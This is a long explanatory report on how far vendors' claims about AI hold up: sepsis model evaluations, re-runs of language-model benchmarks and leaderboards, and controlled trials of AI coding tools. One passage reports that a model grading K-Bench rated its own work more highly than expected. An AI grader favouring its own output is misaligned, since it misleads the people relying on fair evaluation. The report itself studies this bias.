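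*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) independently tested a commercial sepsis model for children in two emergency departments. The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported. After the hospitals turned on its alarm, which prompted nurses to call a team together, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the difference for antibiotics was only borderline significant. Deaths within 30 days went from 45 of 741 children with sepsis before the alarm to 52 of 1,114 afterwards. Chance could explain that difference, and sepsis diagnoses had also risen from 0.28% of visits to 0.34%. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy alone might have rejected a tool that sped up treatment.

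*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, tested an Epic sepsis model by random assignment, which avoids the problem of comparing different years. The trial ran in a single emergency department from August to December 2019, when version 1 was the only version. It analysed 598 patients, as ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports. Staff saw the alarms for 285 of them, while the system silently recorded the alarms for the other 313. The first group got antibiotics sooner and spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the second, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe. Length of stay and deaths in hospital did not differ significantly.

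Tarabichi argued that earlier studies had "assessed how that score worked in isolation", as Case Western Reserve University quotes him, and that the system's role was to support a team. In this trial, both pharmacists and doctors saw the alarms, so the benefit came from the software and the team together, and a hospital that installs only the software may not get it. Still, a model with an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan seems to have helped patients a little in Cleveland. Nobody has shown the same for version 2 in a randomised trial, and Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues both call for research on whether it improves patients' outcomes.

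## Re-running the benchmarks of language models

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and the Michigan team published its test three years later. Outsiders can check a language model much sooner, because anyone who can buy access to the model and get the questions can rerun the benchmark. OpenAI called its new model the world's most intelligent on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, of 3 September 2026. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, had found it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on both of the firm's main indices. On the general index, Astra cost about 40% as much per task as Fable.

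A re-run often gives a different score from the original. The vendor may have exaggerated, but two honest teams can also get different scores from the same model on the same questions.

### How a laboratory produces a launch-day score

To produce a score, a laboratory's staff pick a version of the model, connect it to tools, decide how long it may work on each question, collect the answers and grade them. At OpenAI, separate research teams do this for different benchmarks and pass the results to a central team, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI noted on the launch page that scores "are the maximum at any effort", meaning that it tried several levels of effort, the amount of computing a model spends on reasoning before it answers, and published the best result.

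Forlini compared archived copies of the page from its first two days. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, while the score OpenAI gave for Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Those changes represent only a few problems, because the tier has just 43, two of them public, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* by Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark. If the scores come from the other 41, Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then 34.

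Astra's hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, dropped from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. Some changes helped rivals. For example, Fable 5.1's score on a health benchmark rose from 56.6% to 58.1%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

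Laboratories also need scores for rival models, and they often copy them. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 22 of them, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. Only eight teams had re-run the rival models under one setup, and only eight reports included any test by a third party.

### What can differ between two runs

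The wording of the prompt usually matters little for today's models on simple question sets. Epoch AI found a different prompt in each of four programs that run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. When it varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions.

The choice of grader can affect a benchmark's results. Many benchmarks use a language model to mark the answers, and sometimes that model is also one of those being tested. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, GPT-5.4 marked its own answers as well as the other models'. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-marked the answers, GPT-5.4's score fell by only 0.22 percentage points, the largest change among the nine models. But in *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models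 on scientists' real requests, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own work higher than its general strictness and the other graders' ratings would predict. The excess was about twice the gap between first and second place. This bias is probably larger when graders judge quality than when they check answers against a key.

The tools a model is given often make the biggest difference to its score. A model that writes software or uses a website works inside a scaffold, or harness, a program that gives it instructions and tools. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The gap was far larger for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. OpenAI advertised 99.9%, but the model reached only 62.7% with the standard harness, as Buntz (2026) reported on launch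 day. The foundation behind the benchmark measured both figures. The lower score was still higher than that of any other publicly available model, and it is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with rivals that had only the standard harness.

A laboratory can also give its model several attempts and count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) in one run and eight (17%) in at least one of two runs. More attempts can raise the score much further. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that OpenAI counts some hacking exercises as solved if at least one of 12 attempts works. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 72% under that rule.

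More computing can have a similar effect. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles, while staying within the leaderboard's cost limit. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, quotes both figures from the benchmark's creator.

Vendors sometimes leave out part of a benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical difficulties. Leaving out so few problems can inflate a score by only a few points. If a model scored 70% on the 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 66.8%.

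Finally, the two teams may not be testing the same model. A laboratory may test a version it never sells, and an outsider may test the right model through a faulty service. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models cut answers short or returned errors, which its tests counted as wrong answers. Such faults are most common when a model is new, which is also when readers most want a re-run. An outsider's lower score may therefore be less accurate than the laboratory's.

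Readers can seldom find out which of these settings differed. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and developers supplied none. Benchmark papers also leave out details. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi (2026) audited eight papers on agent benchmarks, and none gave the cost of running the models.

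### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3 and said that it solved a little over 25% of FrontierMath, when other models scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released o3 to the public the following spring, and Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025). The released model scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because even on a test of only 100 questions, the 95% interval around 25% runs from about 17% to 34%.

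OpenAI attributed the gap to differences between the two models. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said that the company had optimised the released version for cost, speed and ordinary use, according to Candid.Technology. Epoch AI had also used an updated version of the problem set. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the foundation behind the ARC puzzles also found the released o3 much weaker than the December version, which supports OpenAI's account. The amount of computing may also have contributed, since extra computing had raised the early version's ARC score by 12 points.

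Nobody has shown that OpenAI's December figure of 25% was false. But it was the score of a model that no customer could use, and readers couldn't tell how much the product would differ from that model. Someone choosing a model in April 2025 should have lowered the figure by more than half, even though OpenAI may have measured it correctly.

By then the benchmark itself had caused a separate dispute. In January 2025 Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was holding back. Epoch AI had needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. As a result, FrontierMath had looked like an independent test, and many of the mathematicians who wrote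 the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying.

OpenAI's ownership of the questions does not explain why o3's score fell, since OpenAI made both versions, but it does raise the worry that a model might have trained on the answers. Epoch AI's later results on Tier 4, the hardest part, are somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems there. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI had not seen (25%) and three of the 28 that it had (11%). Leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern, though eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage.

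In June 2026 Epoch AI published a new version of its own benchmark, FrontierMath, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. A correct solution fails when the answer key is wrong, so the older scores from both OpenAI and Epoch AI were probably somewhat too low.

The o3 figures are out of date. Models passed 90% on FrontierMath in 2026, and Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, or 40 of 41 problems. The gap between o3's 25% and 10% is a useful example of how a preview can differ from a product, but it is irrelevant to how well AI does mathematics today.

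### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by votes. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A model with a 50-point lead is expected to win about 57% of the time, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

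In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests between 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had entered many unnamed versions of a model and published the score of only one. Of the private versions entered from January to March 2025, they traced 27 to Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, ten to Google and none to academic laboratories.

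Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer gains by publishing only its best score, and estimated that testing 20 versions adds about 50 points. A summary elsewhere in the paper still gives about 100 points for ten versions. Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the simulation drew its scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new visitors vote.

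Much of this disagreement comes from what each side assumed about the versions. If 50 versions are equally good, the best score should be about 2.2 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about five. For a gain of 50 points from 20 versions, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 27, and random variation in the votes alone rarely causes that much scatter. The versions would have to differ in quality, so part of the gain would be real, because the developer would have found a better model. Arena makes this point too and adds that helping developers find their best model is good. But that model is better at pleasing Arena's visitors, and other customers may want something else.

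Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of their own models on the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. That is correct, but a developer who could publish the 1069 and drop the 1052 would still have moved up four places by luck. With intervals of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points by chance, which is more than Arena's estimate and much less than the simulation's.

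Both sides had something at stake. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Arena was defending its main product. Arena said that its policy on pre-release tests had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it published scores only for models the developer released. Willison found the last point disappointing because it didn't address the paper's complaint. If the released model is the one that happened to score best, its score is still too high. Arena's planned remedy deals with this better. If a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, Arena will mark the score as "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 new votes.

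*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) calculates whether a published lead is larger than hidden testing alone could produce under stated assumptions. A lead that fails this check may still be real, and the paper does not accuse any developer of hidden testing.

Reports in 2025 also claimed that Meta had published Llama 4 results from an internal version rather than the one it was releasing. Meta denied inflating its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recounts. If the reports were right, the score belonged to a model that buyers could not get, as with o3.

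### When outsiders re-run many scores

Famous gaps are a poor guide to the typical one, because nobody writes a news story about a score that held up. Epoch AI compared eight developers' scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs of the same models, which date from 2023 to 2025:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
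| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

The gaps between the developers' scores and Epoch AI's average 0.7 points, and none is statistically significant, including the largest, for Meta's Llama 4. Mistral had not published its own score, so its row uses an outside figure that the company endorsed. Without that row, six of the seven gaps favour the developer and the average is 1.1 points. That may be a slight bias or just chance, since Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of two to three points.

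A larger project from 2026 found an even smaller average gap, about 0.2 points in the developers' favour. Its methodology page, *How We Built This*, describes how the team used AI to match developers' scores with outside scores for the same model and benchmark.

Only 15 benchmarks had enough matched scores. The team excluded pairs in which the model or the benchmark version differed, so a case like o3, with one score from a preview and another from the released model, would probably not count as a match. The team also flagged the most extreme gaps as possible data errors. The method cannot detect whether a model trained on the benchmark's questions, because leaked questions raise the developer's score and the outsider's by the same amount.

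Reuel and colleagues did not restrict their collection to matching setups, and they found much more disagreement. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores diverged by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. This is consistent with the 0.2 points because differences in opposite directions can average out, and many of them come from the test setup. Together, the results suggest that most developers report honest scores on standard question sets, but that readers can't safely draw conclusions from a gap of a few points between scores from different sources. The same paper found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.

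### One correct answer or sixteen

An accurate score can mislead a buyer who needs something the benchmark does not measure. Most benchmarks record how often a model answers correctly on a single try. A company that wants a model to read thousands of invoices also needs to know whether the model will get the same simple task right every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The researchers had 18 models answer every question six times and calculated from the answers the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which is 16 correct answers in a row.

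| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Small differences between models grow on the stricter measure, where Claude Opus 5.5 goes from less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29 points behind. Some of that gap comes from answers that Anthropic's safety filters blocked. Counting those as correct would raise Opus 5.5 from 63.0% to 67.4%.

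Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because it tended to get a given question either always right or always wrong. Customers can find and work around a mistake that occurs every time more easily than one that comes and goes. Intermittent mistakes account for about half of the shortfall across all 18 models.

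Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during a trial in mid-2026, so the exam is harder for models than ordinary work would be. The 86% therefore does not mean that leading models fail one everyday task in seven. People working alone with pen and paper also made mistakes. They got 91% of the original questions right, a lower score than the best models got on a single try, and nobody tested whether they would have been right 16 times in a row.

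The researchers work for Google, which makes two of the five best models, and a Google model graded the answers. They had a Claude model check the answers marked wrong, and it judged only 3% of them possibly correct. An OpenAI model came first. Given that check and the ranking, readers have little reason to trust the study less because it comes from a vendor.

### A claim that held up in part: Claude Mythos Preview

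In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Sceptics suspected marketing, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to do as well on several tests. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence treats finding weaknesses and exploiting them as separate claims.

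The evidence supports Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit weaknesses. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index is not fully independent, because some of its scores come from the developers' own publications. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and both models were close to the maximum score on some of the tests. Mixing up versions therefore made Mythos Preview look worse, although it had made o3 look better than the product. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls the model a step up from earlier ones.

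The claim about finding weaknesses is harder to assess. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws, but nobody has published that comparison. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier AI tools had. But curl is one unusually difficult case, and other companies were far more impressed.

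Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly much better at exploiting weaknesses, and that its advantage in finding them may come mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. The announcement's claim about exploitation, the more dangerous ability, was therefore not just hype.

### Claims that carry their own check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. A reader going only by who wrote the proof should have been very wary, because Alpöge worked for the vendor and proving such a famous conjecture was excellent advertising for its product.

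Outsiders confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified it on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran further checks and confirmed both this result and a more general one in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People could confirm the result without trusting Anthropic or reading all 17 million lines, because they only had to make sure that the formal statement at the end was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumed nothing unproved. Readers therefore have no reason to discount the theorem.

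The computer check confirms the theorem but not the company's other claims about it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That may well be true, but it is a vendor's description of its own product, and Lean cannot confirm it. A similar question about credit has caused a dispute over OpenAI's computer-checked result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The answer does not affect whether the proof is correct. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

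How much to discount a vendor's claim therefore depends on how easily outsiders can check it. A computer can check a formal proof in a day. Anyone with access to a model can run the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and developers' scores on it are on average within a point or so of outsiders' results. Tests that need a private harness or a great deal of computing are much harder to repeat, and the gap can reach tens of points. Nobody outside OpenAI could have re-run the test behind o3's December score, because nobody else had the model. A developer that expects outsiders to repeat its test within a week also has less to gain from a flattering score, so easy checks help to keep claims accurate even before anyone runs them.

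Re-running a benchmark can be cheap, but it doesn't catch every problem. If the questions have leaked, a re-run will reproduce the inflated score, and re-running a single-try test will not show that a model is inconsistent. Someone also has to do the re-run. Several groups will check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the day it appears, but a small company's score on an obscure benchmark may never get a second test, even if one would cost only a few dollars.

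## Controlled trials of AI assistance at work

A benchmark measures what a model can do on its own, not whether staff get more done with it. To find that out, researchers let people use an AI tool for some of the work and compare it with work done without the tool. Programming is the best field for comparing vendors' results with independent ones, because both vendors and outside researchers have run such trials on AI coding tools. With AI, programmers needed 56% less time in the best-known vendor-authored trial and 19% more in the best-known independent one.

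### GitHub Copilot and one small web server

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released it to the public in June 2022. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial run in the weeks before the release. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft or GitHub.

"The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity: Evidence from GitHub Copilot" reports a trial of 95 freelance programmers hired through Upwork, most of them from India and Pakistan, of whom 45 were randomly given Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server that passed 12 automatic tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval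 runs from 21% to 89%, so on a task that takes 161 minutes without Copilot, it might save anywhere from about half an hour to well over two hours.

Only 35 people in each group finished the task and the survey, so a quarter of the participants are missing from the comparison. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but the people who finished may have differed between groups. If Copilot helped some weak programmers finish, their slow times raised the Copilot group's average, and the true saving was larger than 56%. If some weak programmers gave up because Copilot frustrated them, the true saving was smaller.

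The estimate may also be too high because the sample was small. The interval implies a standard error of about 17 points. If Copilot really saved 30% on this task, a trial of this size would reach significance about 41% of the time, and the average saving in those significant results would be about 46% by Gelman and Carlin's method. Even the bottom of the interval, though, is a useful saving.

The task is a bigger problem than the sample. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested one standardised exercise, writing a small web server from scratch, rather than collaboration on a large project, and that they had not examined the quality of the code. They still considered what a 55.8% gain would mean for the 4.6 million Americans in computer and mathematical jobs, most of whom mainly do other kinds of work.

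### Three companies test Copilot on their own staff

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied developers doing their ordinary work in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before others got it. The trials began with 1,746 developers at Microsoft, 320 at Accenture and 3,054 at the manufacturer. The companies ran them between 2022 and 2023 to decide whether to adopt the tool, and later shared the data. Two of the six researchers, including Peng, worked at Microsoft and four at universities. The researchers had records that outsiders would have struggled to get, but they had no control over how the companies ran the trials.

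Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with an interval from about 6% to 46%. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review before they become part of the shared program. If working hours and the size of a pull request stayed the same, each one took about 21% less time. That is less than half the saving in the web server trial, although the product was the same and Microsoft employees were again among the authors.

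The 26% applies to people who used Copilot, and many who could have used it did not. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the trial early in April because the control group wanted the tool too. To estimate the effect on people who used the tool, Cui and colleagues scaled up the difference between the groups. Suppose an invited group completes 10% more work than the control group, and 40% of the invited people use the tool. If the whole gain came from those users, they completed 25% more on average. A manager who only offers the tool should expect a gain nearer 10%.

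Microsoft's trial has nearly two thirds of the weight in the 26% average. The estimate was 27% in Microsoft's trial, 18% in Accenture's and 54% in the manufacturer's. Without Microsoft the average would be about 24%, so the seller's result is in line with its customers'. But the customers' trials were too small to prove much by themselves, with a combined interval of about −10% to 57%.

Cui and colleagues also disclosed a trial that Accenture abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. In a rough analysis of that trial, Copilot users had 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including it lowers the average estimated gain from 26% to 21%. According to the registry entry for *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024), the researchers registered the trials publicly only in October 2024, long after the experiments had ended. They called it a post-registration,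 but a late entry can't show which outcomes or methods they had chosen beforehand.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

In 2025 METR published a trial with a very different result, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. Because the tasks were listed before the assignment, nobody could look more productive by splitting one job into three.

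Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder according to the forecasts, so the researchers adjusted for that. Participants reported their own working times, which could be partly checked against their screen recordings.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the result and found evidence for five, among them the programmers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI. Participants accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers say these explanations are tentative, given how few people took part. They also warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

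The trial tested AI tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. It is not evidence about today's models. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake.

METR tried to update its earlier trial with a second experiment, begun in August 2025, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). The returning group's result is easy to misread because METR writes it as a speedup of −18%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, describes that group's estimate as essentially unchanged, when it had gone from 19% more time with AI to 18% less.

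METR itself considers both new figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they held back certain tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that take two hours each, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. Over all ten, AI saves 20%. If the programmer withholds those four because they might have to do them without AI, the trial will find no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

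A year later, METR found stronger signs of a speedup in a different kind of study. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

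### Felt speed and measured speed

Before METR's first trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, when in fact it had increased it by 19%. Their forecasts for single tasks correlated well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, but they misjudged the AI's effect. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

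People don't always overestimate the benefit of AI tools. In the Copilot trial, users estimated an average productivity gain of 35%, well below the measured saving. But programmers in the control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average estimate, so the users' estimates probably reflected their expectations more than their experience.

Another source of error is that AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build in one hour a chart that would have taken ten, and honestly report working ten times as fast. If nobody would have spent ten hours on the chart, the researcher has gained far less than nine hours. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times.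 METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest figures of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may well be overrepresented.

Even measured times can mislead for the same reason. In a separate analysis of seven of its staff, METR (2026) estimated that AI sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13, but warned that their overall productivity had risen much less.

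Vendors still rely on what their staff report. According to *Vibe Coding*, Anthropic's internal study combined a large self-assessed gain with a rise in pull requests per engineer. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its size and the wording of its questions.

### More code, and somewhat more software

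Two large studies from 2026 measured output with newer tools, but neither used random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered that pull requests per engineer double within a year. The average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. The company, a customer of the AI vendors, supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

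He and colleagues do not credit AI with the whole increase. When they compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, AI accounted for a rise of about 46%. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at the same time, perhaps because of better models, automatic review or other factors. They estimate that AI's true effect is between 46% and 109%.

Setting a target for a number can distort it, so the researchers also checked whether developers were merely splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request had instead grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The steady rate of reversals is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

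*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, including agents that work unattended, developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install).

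Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks. If a team spends half its time writing code and half reviewing and testing it, a tool that writes code instantly can at most double the team's output. They checked four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used them. The study relied partly on Microsoft's internal data about who used which tool, so a vendor's cooperation doesn't always lead to a flattering result.

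### The same tools by different endpoints

| Endpoint | Study | People and work | Tools | Random assignment | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on a set task | Peng and colleagues | Freelancers, one small web server | 2022 | Yes | 56% less time |
| Time on own tasks | Becker and colleagues | 16 experts on large, old projects | Early 2025 | Yes | 19% more time |
| Time on own tasks | METR | 57 open-source developers | Late 2025 | Yes, but they withheld tasks | 18% less (returning), 4% less (new) |
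| Pull requests | Cui and colleagues | Staff of three large companies | 2022–23 | Yes | 26% more |
| Pull requests | He and colleagues | One company keen on AI | 2025–26 | No | 46% to 109% more |
| Commits | Demirer and colleagues | Over 100,000 GitHub developers | 2022–26 | No | 180% more |
| Releases | Demirer and colleagues | The same developers | 2022–26 | No | 30% more |
| Users' own estimate | Peng and colleagues | The freelancers above | 2022 | No | 35% more productive |
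| Users' own estimate | Becker and colleagues | The 16 experts above | Early 2025 | No | 20% less time |
| Users' own estimate | METR | 349 technical workers | Early 2026 | No | 3 times as fast; 1.4 to 2 times the value |

When asked, 16 people said AI had saved them 20% of their time, but when researchers timed them on the same tasks, they took 19% longer with it. Among the GitHub developers, AI's effect on commits is six times as large as its effect on releases.

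Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity in the literature, of which a single study typically uses five. Besides the statistical problem of testing several endpoints, this choice lets a vendor pick one that its product raises almost by definition. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), a paper on Copilot, measured productivity by how often programmers accepted the tool's suggestions, although a programmer can accept a suggestion and then spend an hour repairing it. The justification was that programmers who accept more suggestions say they are more productive, but self-reported productivity is also a weak endpoint.

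### What random assignment protects against

People who choose to use a tool differ from those who do not. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the early adopters were already producing far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used AI, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have attributed that existing lead to the tool. He and colleagues avoided this by comparing developers with their own past output. They still had to assume that without AI the adopters' output would have changed in the same way as everyone else's, an assumption that random assignment makes unnecessary.

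Without random assignment, a study can overstate or understate a tool's effect. Cui and colleagues found a 26% gain in pull requests using random assignment, but only 6% using a method that did not rely on it alone. Demirer and colleagues estimated that early, Copilot-style tools raised commits by about 40%, whereas the randomised trials found 14%, with an interval from about −6% to 33%. Part of that gap may come from differences between company staff and developers on public GitHub.

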